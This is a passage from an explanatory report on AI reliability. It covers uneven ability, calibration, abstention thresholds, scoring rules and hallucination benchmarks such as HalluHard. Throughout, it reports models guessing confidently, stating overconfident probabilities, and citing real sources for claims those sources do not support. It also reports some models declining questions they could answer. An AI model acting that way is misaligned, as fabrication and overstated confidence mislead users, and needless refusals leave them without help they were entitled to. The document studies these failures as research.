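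A 50% success rate is also an average over different tasks, some of which a model always completes and some of which it always fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks where results were mixed.

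### Measuring uneven ability

Researchers call this uneven profile "jaggedness", a term that Morris and colleagues credit to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. In that study, people's sense of a task's difficulty did not predict whether AI could do it. Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, propose measuring jaggedness relative to people, who are also better at some things than others. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the average of many people would count as smooth.

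They start by expressing the model's score $x_i$ on each task $i$ as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average human score and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation among people. Some models do so much better than people at a task that one result would swamp the rest, so they cut off $z_i$ at a limit such as 3 in either direction, giving $z'_i$. The list of these values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index is their standard deviation across the $N$ tasks:

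$$J=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (z'_i-\bar z')^2}$$

An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people on everything. A uniformly bad model would also score 0, so the index has to be read together with the average $\bar z'$.

Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | Mathematics, $z'$ | Visual puzzles, $z'$ | Average | $J$ |
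|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the difference between their scores. The newer model is less jagged, mainly because its puzzle score rose from 41% to 75% while its mathematics score had less room to improve.

Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration and leave real measurement to future work. The result depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. Those who sit the AIME are already strong at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and its index would rise to about 2.0 with no change in the model. Each $x_i$ is also an average, so a model that scored 94.6% by failing nearly all the unusual cases would have the same $z_i$ as one with the same score whose mistakes were evenly spread.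 A smooth profile therefore wouldn't rule out elementary mistakes within a task.

### Whether larger models stop failing easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared smaller and larger models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams, with questions graded by how hard people find them. The larger models answered more questions correctly but still failed some of the easy ones, so users could not safely skip checking answers at any level of difficulty. The larger models also avoided answering less often, and they gave wrong answers to many questions that a smaller model would have avoided. Scoring rules that reward guessing may encourage this.

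Those models are now several generations old, but METR's later measurements support part of the finding. The flat curve of Claude Opus 4.5 shows that a model can get much better at long tasks while hardly becoming more reliable on short ones. One participant in the LessWrong discussion calculated that Opus had completed a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. However, most of the tasks in the shorter group were about cybersecurity, and the old task set had 14 tasks between one and four hours, so the lower success rate on shorter tasks may be due to the subject or to chance.

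Across METR's whole set of tasks, models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Human difficulty is therefore still a useful guide to where a model will fail on average, although a model can fail any particular easy task.

### Striking failures and faulty questions

Famous mistakes are an unrepresentative sample of chatbots' answers. If people ask a chatbot 100 million questions a day and it makes an absurd mistake on one in 100,000, that is 1,000 absurd mistakes a day, and a screenshot of one is enough for a news story. The car-wash question spread because chatbots failed to answer "drive". Researchers also select for mistakes when they build tests around known weaknesses or choose questions that a strong model fails, as Wu and colleagues did with their impossible plans.

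A single failure may also depend on the wording of the request. In the eye-chart study, Claude read 98.6% of the symbols correctly when given a full prompt through its programming interface, and 50.1% when given a shortened one. Someone who tried only the short prompt might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

Some of a model's apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key. Suppose 5% of a test's labels are wrong and a model answers 97% of the questions correctly. It will appear to get nearly 8% of them wrong, and about five of those eight percentage points will come from the bad labels. Bad labels account for a larger share of apparent mistakes in better models, so easy questions that the best models "fail" need checking by hand.

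Faulty test problems are common. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. At least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). These 138 problems made up 27.6% of the test, so at least 16% of the whole test was faulty. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

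Another figure of 42% deserves less weight. Stanford HAI's summary gives it as the share of invalid questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. But the chart behind it is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 questions a method ranks as most suspicious that are actually invalid. If so, about 21 of the 50 flagged questions were invalid, and the full test has more than a thousand questions.

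Faulty labels can't explain the results on clocks, because people answered the same questions and scored about 90% against the same answer key. Only five people took part at the launch, but the gap between people and models is more than 70 points, so the human average doesn't need to be precise.

### Weaknesses that close quickly

The best score on ClockBench was 13.3% at its launch in September 2025. Popular Science later reported 39.4%, and by September 2026 the best score was 66.7%, although Safar had expanded the test in the meantime. Illingworth argues that the gap shrank because clock faces have right answers and anyone can generate unlimited labelled examples, so the task became easy to train for once a test had drawn attention to it. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no evidence about how the newer models were trained. If he is right, progress on clocks may not carry over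 to other visual tasks, just as the training by Fu and colleagues didn't carry over to unfamiliar clocks.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for by generating labelled examples. It places a model in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra had scored 62.7% under its standard conditions. The March result was therefore not a lasting limit of such models.

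On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when the surrounding software included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the material available to it while it works. The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models. But the same model scored 37 points higher with these features, so a low score can also reflect what the software lets a model keep track of.

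## Measuring doubt and declining to answer

A signal of doubt can help users choose which answers to check, or let software withhold doubtful ones, but only if the signal is stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. Someone also has to set the level of doubt at which an answer is checked or withheld.

### How researchers measure calibration

To check calibration, researchers collect many answers and sort them into bins by the model's confidence. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. On a plot of one against the other, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error sums up the diagram in one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin $b$:

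$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 480 (80%) are right, and 400 answers at 60% confidence, of which 240 (60%) are right. Its calibration error is $0.6\times 0.1+0.4\times 0=0.06$.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows in two diagrams that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training than before. The diagrams cover part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. OpenAI grouped the answer options, A to D, by the probability GPT-4 gave them, then plotted how often the options in each group were correct. It described the damage to calibration as significant.

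The same stated probability can be close to the true accuracy in one model and far too high in another. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was correct 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was correct only 55% of the time when it gave a similar probability.

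A model can have a low calibration error and still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. A model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error, though it never hallucinates.

### What post-training does to calibration

A model's confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer. In free text, a model might write "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the probability of either wording understates its confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had each model answer every question 50 times at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. They took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers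 mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

The tests, more than 650 in all, covered four families of models, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration with an argument like the one Kalai and colleagues make for their theorem on base models: pretraining should make any easy adjustment that reduces the loss. For example, a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time could reduce its loss by making its most common answer a little less probable. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its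 loss. They assume that pretraining makes these adjustments, and support this only with partial proofs and their experiments.

The adjustment is easy only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Base models could not easily do this when they wrote out their working on mathematics problems, and their calibration was poor. They were underconfident. The most common answer was nearly always right, but many of the 50 attempts ended in other answers.

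Training that rewards right answers has a different optimum from training on cross-entropy. As with the translated pronouns, always giving an answer that has a 70% chance of being right scores better than drawing answers at random in proportion to their chances, so this training pushes the model towards giving the same answer in all 50 attempts. The model's measured confidence then rises to 100%, but its answer still has only a 70% chance of being right.

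Comparing versions of one model helps to show which stage of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested a base version of Mistral-7B, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version that also had preference training, which makes the answers people prefer more probable. The version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a change in the same direction in four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference training than after imitation training. The four families share much of their training data and methods, so they count as fewer than four independent cases.

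Training by imitation alone may also cause overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that it made models visibly overconfident on MMLU. Label smoothing reduced the problem with almost no loss of accuracy. This technique trains the model to give the correct token slightly less than 100% probability and to spread the rest over the other tokens, so training encourages extreme confidence less.

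Some of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in conversations, so they could not separate the effects of the training from those of the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. Someone who wants a model to check its answer may therefore get a more cautious judgement by pasting it into a new conversation.

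### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to measure a model's doubt is to ask it how confident it is, as a percentage. But the model produces that number the way it produces any other text, so the number may reflect how people usually talk about such questions rather than how often the model is right. The vision models that miscounted legs and stripes reported an average confidence of 91% but were right only about 18% of the time.

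Another method, called P(True), shows the model a proposed answer in a new conversation and asks whether it is correct. The software then reads the probabilities of the two possible replies instead of asking for a percentage. Moon treats the result only as a raw score, because it has to be recalibrated on labelled answers before it can be used as a probability. If 60% of the labelled answers with a score of 0.9 are right, the software then treats a score of 0.9 as a 60% probability.

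Recalibration depends on the questions used for it. Moon recalibrated P(True) on one set of trivia questions, then used the recalibrated score to decide which questions the model should answer in another set, PopQA. At a required confidence of 75%, this method did worse than adding a line to the prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday will often give different dates when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Kalai's. Checking whether repeated answers agree is therefore a useful way to measure doubt, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities. It takes more compute, because the model has to generate several answers.

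A few attempts give only a noisy measure of how consistently a model answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and a different wrong answer each time it fails. Two attempts will agree only 64% of the time, so a program that requires agreement will often withhold an answer that the model usually gets right. Fifty attempts would show clearly that the model gives the same answer about 80% of the time.

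Repeating a question doesn't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Most of the models that answered "walk" to the car wash question did so in every run, so a check for agreement would have passed their answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to address this during training. The model answers each question several times, and the reward depends on both whether the answers are right and how well they agree, so that wrong answers shouldn't gain support by matching one another.

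### Conformal prediction

Neither stated confidence nor agreement comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one by turning any score of doubt, however crude, into a set of answers that contains the true answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 80%. It has three steps:

1. Take $n$ labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on. For each one, calculate how surprising the true answer was, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
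2. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the cut-off, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses.
3. For a new input, list every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new case comes from the same population as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$. With $C(X)$ for the list of answers to input $X$ and $Y$ for the true answer, this gives

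$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

The argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate or calibrated. A bad model still meets the guarantee, but its lists are longer.

The guarantee is an average over the whole population, so it can fail for part of the population, as the pile of smudged digits shows. Suppose the digit reader has 999 labelled forms and the target is 80%, so $k$ is 800. The true digit has a score of 0 on about 470 clean forms, 0.34 on about 350 smudged 1s and 0.66 on about 180 smudged 7s. The 800th smallest score is 0.34, so the list for every blot contains "1" but not "7". Across the pile, the lists contain the true digit 82% of the time, which meets the target, but they do so for all of the 1s and only 40% of the 7s.

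One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each digit. The cut-off for 7s then rises to 0.66, and the list for a blot becomes "1 or 7". The guarantee now holds for both digits, but the reader no longer picks a single digit for any blot. Someone must also think of the groups in advance and collect enough labelled examples of each.

The guarantee no longer holds when the population changes. In the office where 60% of the digits are 7s, lists made with the original cut-off would contain the true digit only 64% of the time.

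The software can also use the length of the list to decide when to decline. It might enter a digit if the list contains only one and pass the form to a person if it contains two. With a target of 80%, it would still enter "1" for every blot. With a target of 90%, the cut-off rises to 0.66 and the list for every blot contains two digits, so all of those forms go to a person.

### When declining is better than guessing

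How much doubt justifies declining depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and declining earns 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)L$$

This is above zero only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

Moon credits this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. If a mistake loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%. At a 60% chance of being right, guessing scores $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$ on average, so declining is better.

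| Penalty for a wrong answer, $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The digit reader has a 66% chance of being right about a blot, so it should answer when $L$ is 1 and decline when $L$ is 3. On 1,000 forms with $L=3$, answering everything scores $820-540=280$ points, while declining only the blots scores 470. Declining gives up 350 right answers to avoid 180 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only because the penalty for each wrong answer is so high.

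The rule works only if the model's probabilities match how often it is right. A model that assigns 90% to answers that are right only 60% of the time will answer at $L=3$ and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

Penalties also differ between questions. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, therefore gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty. Language models compared the questions four at a time and picked the ones where a failure would have the greatest and the least consequences. Declining a question that has an answer also has a cost $C$, because the user then has to look elsewhere. The model should answer if

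$$p\ge\frac{L-C}{1+L}$$

With $C=2$, the main value used, the threshold for $L=3$ falls from 75% to 25%. A developer who ignores the harm of unhelpful refusals will therefore set the threshold much too high.

Half of the questions in UtilityBench have no proper answer, for instance because information is missing, and the model should decline them. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75.0% of the answerable questions, up from GPT-5's 60.8%, but correctly declined only 62.4% of the rest, down from 79.6%. After Lei and colleagues applied the penalties, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score was slightly lower than GPT-5's (0.730 against 0.735). The overall scores depend on penalties that language models estimated, although people checked a selection.

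### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Right-or-wrong scoring gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, zero. The penalty $L$ and the threshold are then both 0, so guessing never lowers the expected score, and raises it whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get between two and three right on average, while one that declines gets none. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice on any such test with a limited number of possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance of being correct.

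"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten tests that appear on popular leaderboards and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. That test, WildBench, rates chatbot replies on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't really help gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model might still score higher by inventing an answer than by admitting uncertainty.

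Two OpenAI models show how much accuracy can conceal. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when told always to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

The older o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini would have the higher score if scoring deducted more than about a twelfth of a point for each wrong answer. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, so its lower accuracy without that instruction came from declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues published an earlier comparison in September 2025, with error rates of 75% for o4-mini and 26% for a version of GPT-5-mini that reasons before answering.

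Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because developers choose and train models to do well on such tests. The proof shows only what a test rewards. They didn't train models under different scoring systems to see whether the scoring causes the guessing, so this part of the argument is plausible but untested.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores would discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026 they ran SimpleQA on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and checked whether its answers were consistent. If they were, the software kept the first answer. Otherwise it returned "I don't know".

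The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring stated in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. The prompt offered partial credit for declining instead of a penalty for errors. The two are equivalent: if declining earns $t=L/(1+L)$ and a wrong answer earns nothing, the best threshold is the same. Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it:

| Model | Unstated, $L=0$ | Unstated, $L=1$ | Stated, $L=0$ | Stated, $L=1$ |
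|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the scoring was not stated, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its penalised score from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that its wrong answers fell by about 30 percentage points, from 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

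When the scoring was stated, the check improved all four models' scores at both penalties. But the check was different at $L=0$, where the prompt required an answer to every question. Instead of declining, the model picked the better of its two answers. The improvement in the $L=0$ column therefore shows that choosing between two answers helps slightly, not that declining no longer reduces accuracy.

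Telling the models how they would be scored also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's penalised score from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it to guess, which suggests that it normally declines to answer many questions it could get right.

The researchers list several limits. They used each service's default settings and didn't adjust for cost, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the models. Real users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, and a test that states the penalty doesn't measure whether a model can judge the stakes. Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined also leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess...". Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which made GPT-5 and both of the smaller models.

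### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The four models generally declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher.

Moon tested the smaller open models more closely and found that the threshold had almost no effect. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one. In the worst case, 40% of a model's decisions were inconsistent in this way. A model that declines often may therefore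 be responding to the wording of the prompt rather than the penalty.

These models also failed when they didn't have to estimate their own chances. Moon told them the probability that an answer was right, stated the scoring, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. A lack of self-knowledge can't explain this result. But the models were small and were right only 35% to 61% of the time when they had to answer every question, so the result may not generalize to the best current models.

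Studies of other models found that confidence has some influence on whether they decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B declined more often when its confidence was lower and when the prompt set a higher threshold. With no threshold in the prompt, it tended to decline when its confidence was below about 39%, which would be the best policy if a mistake lost about 0.6 points. A model can also be too cautious. In a test by Kumaran and colleagues, cited by Moon, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%.

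In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence barely changed when the penalty for wrong answers rose. This is appropriate, since a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. But the models also kept answering, and their scores on difficult tests fell well below zero. Because the models didn't use their stated confidence to decide when to decline, it may be safer for separate software to apply a confidence threshold, provided that someone has recalibrated the confidence scores on similar questions.

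### A leaderboard that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a public test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining to answer earns 0. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and only three models scored above zero when the test launched in November 2025.

The leaderboard also lists a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It isn't the share of all questions that a model got wrong, but the share of its non-correct responses that were wrong answers:

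$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong, its hallucination rate is 100%, while a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, left out questions that had become too easy. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, which means it almost always declined when it didn't have the right answer. But Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A related model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the highest net score.

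The missing figures follow from the published ones, because the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Those marked "about" in this table come from that arithmetic:

| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
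| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | about 37% | about 86% | 20 |

Of the two November models, Fable 5.1 would rank higher if there were no penalty for mistakes, and Carbon would rank higher if the penalty were more than about half a point per mistake.

GPT-5.5's results come from the older, easier set of questions, so they can't be compared directly with the other two. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed it as the most accurate model but only third on net score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 because it was wrong on at most 23% of the questions, although its accuracy was no higher than 56%. GPT-5.5 was right more often than not. Its hallucination rate of about 86% means that when it didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

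## What search and longer reasoning change

A model that is unsure of an answer can sometimes reduce its uncertainty instead of declining to answer. Searching the web gives it more evidence, so it has less to guess. Reasoning for longer helps it use evidence it already has from the question or its training, but can't supply a fact that is in neither.

Suppose a model never saw a particular person's birthday in training. Its working $W$ then depends only on the question, on what it did learn and on random numbers, none of which has any connection with that date. However long the working is, every date $d$ remains as probable as before:

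$$P(\text{birthday}=d\mid W)=P(\text{birthday}=d)=\tfrac{1}{365}$$

If the model instead finds a web page that gives birthdays correctly 95% of the time, the date on the page has a 95% chance of being right. By contrast, the model can count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by reasoning alone, because the answer follows from the question.

### A test of cited claims

Search works very well on short factual questions. GPT-5 got about half of the SimpleQA questions right when Kalai and colleagues tested it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 95.1% with reasoning and web search. Fan, Delsad and colleagues wanted a test that would stay difficult even with search, so they wrote 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each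 conversation has three answers.

Outside programming, the model has to cite a source for each factual claim. Checking then takes four steps:

1. A language model extracts individual claims from the answer, each with its source.
2. A program searches for the source up to five times and fetches full texts, including PDF files.
3. The program picks out the passages most relevant to the claim.
4. A judge model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.

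A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails on either point. For programming, the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if it contains even one nonexistent package, function or installation command. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the opening questions in each of the other three fields and checked up to five claims per answer.

These are the hallucination rates for the two models that they tested with and without search:

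| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus, but with search GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus did slightly worse on programming.

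The rates are high partly because the test is demanding. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The judge also fails claims that are only partly supported by their sources, and it once rejected a reference because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. So a rate of 30% doesn't mean 30% of the claims were false. On a sample of research answers, the judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of the references and 88% of the content, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively.

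### Real sources that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported the two kinds of failure separately. The judge's instructions count any claim with a bad reference as unsupported too, so the last column subtracts one from the other to show roughly how often a model cited a real source for something it doesn't contain:

| Model | Wrong or nonexistent source | Claim unsupported | Real source, claim unsupported |
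|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 46% |
| The same with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 45% |
| The same with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 23% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models. But GPT-5.2 still attached unsupported claims to real sources about as often as before.

A model can confirm that a paper exists from a search result alone, because the title appears on many pages. The results of the paper's third experiment may appear only in the full text, and the models in this test couldn't open PDF files from the links they found. A model with only a title and a few lines of summary still has to guess the details, and it tends to write what papers on that subject usually report. Fan and colleagues suggest the same thing happens in training, where titles recur often and fine details rarely do.

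In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrongly wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

Opus's larger improvement may come partly from the sources it cited. With search on, it cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. An encyclopedia page is easier to open and read, so a claim based on one is more likely to match its source. The comparison doesn't show that Opus reads research papers more carefully than GPT-5.2.

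A genuine citation can also make an error harder to notice. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. It found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so this finding needs independent confirmation.

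Better evidence can help more than further searching. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that gave models summaries of relevant articles by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, along with each claim they had to judge. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The researchers concluded that the models mainly lacked the right information, not reasoning ability. However, a fact-checker's summary often states the verdict, so the test came close to giving the models the answers. The study shows that models can use good evidence that someone else has found for them.

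### Little-known subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues found that models usually made up more answers about real but obscure artworks and papers than about invented ones, where they declined to answer more often. Some of the 350 short questions in the test were about works by little-known artists or papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers that the researchers had invented. For example, one asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, a real work, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, which doesn't exist.

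Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure subjects leave some traces in the training data, while invented ones leave none. A few traces can be enough for a model to recognise an artist without knowing the size of a particular painting. The model then has some chance of guessing the size correctly, and tests that reward guessing make it more likely to try. This doesn't happen with an invented title, because nothing in the training data supports any continuation.

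This explanation is plausible but untested. The models may have been reacting only to wording that made the titles sound invented. A convincing fake, such as a plausible court case that nobody brought, could still fool them.

### Mistakes that return later in a conversation

A model writes each new answer with its earlier answers as part of the input. In the legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates rose from one answer to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, much as a model that has written "Sterling" goes on to describe the 1967 film.

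As evidence, they counted how many of the incorrect references in the first answers to research questions came up again later. The share ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek's reasoning model (16 of 433) to 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166). These shares seem too small to explain the whole rise. Some of the repeats may also be fresh guesses, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can guess the same reference twice. A proper test of the explanation would be to correct the first answer and check whether the later ones improve.

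Programming conversations showed the opposite trend. They tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which left the model fewer details to make up.

### When more reasoning helps

Reasoning reduced hallucinations for some models even without search. Fan and colleagues varied how much reasoning two models did on the legal questions:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Different sources cited |
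|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | low | 46.2% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Turning reasoning on made a large difference to GPT-5.2, but adding more did not consistently help. Going from low to medium effort raised the error rate by almost five percentage points. That rise could be due to chance, since all the claims come from 100 conversations and claims from the same conversation probably share mistakes.

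Opus's failure rate fell only slightly at high effort, and its answers contained more claims, so the number of failed claims rose. The researchers checked 1,184 claims at low effort and 1,454 at high effort. At the rates in the table, about 547 failed at low effort and about 651 at high effort.

Reasoning increased the share of Python answers with invented code from 28.7% to 34.7% for GPT-5, from 22.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.2, and from 48.7% to 59.7% for DeepSeek's model. Each figure is based on only 150 answers, but the increase appeared in all three models. The reason isn't clear, since the two GPT models improved in the other three programming languages. Models usually invented the least code in Python, so there may have been less for reasoning to correct.

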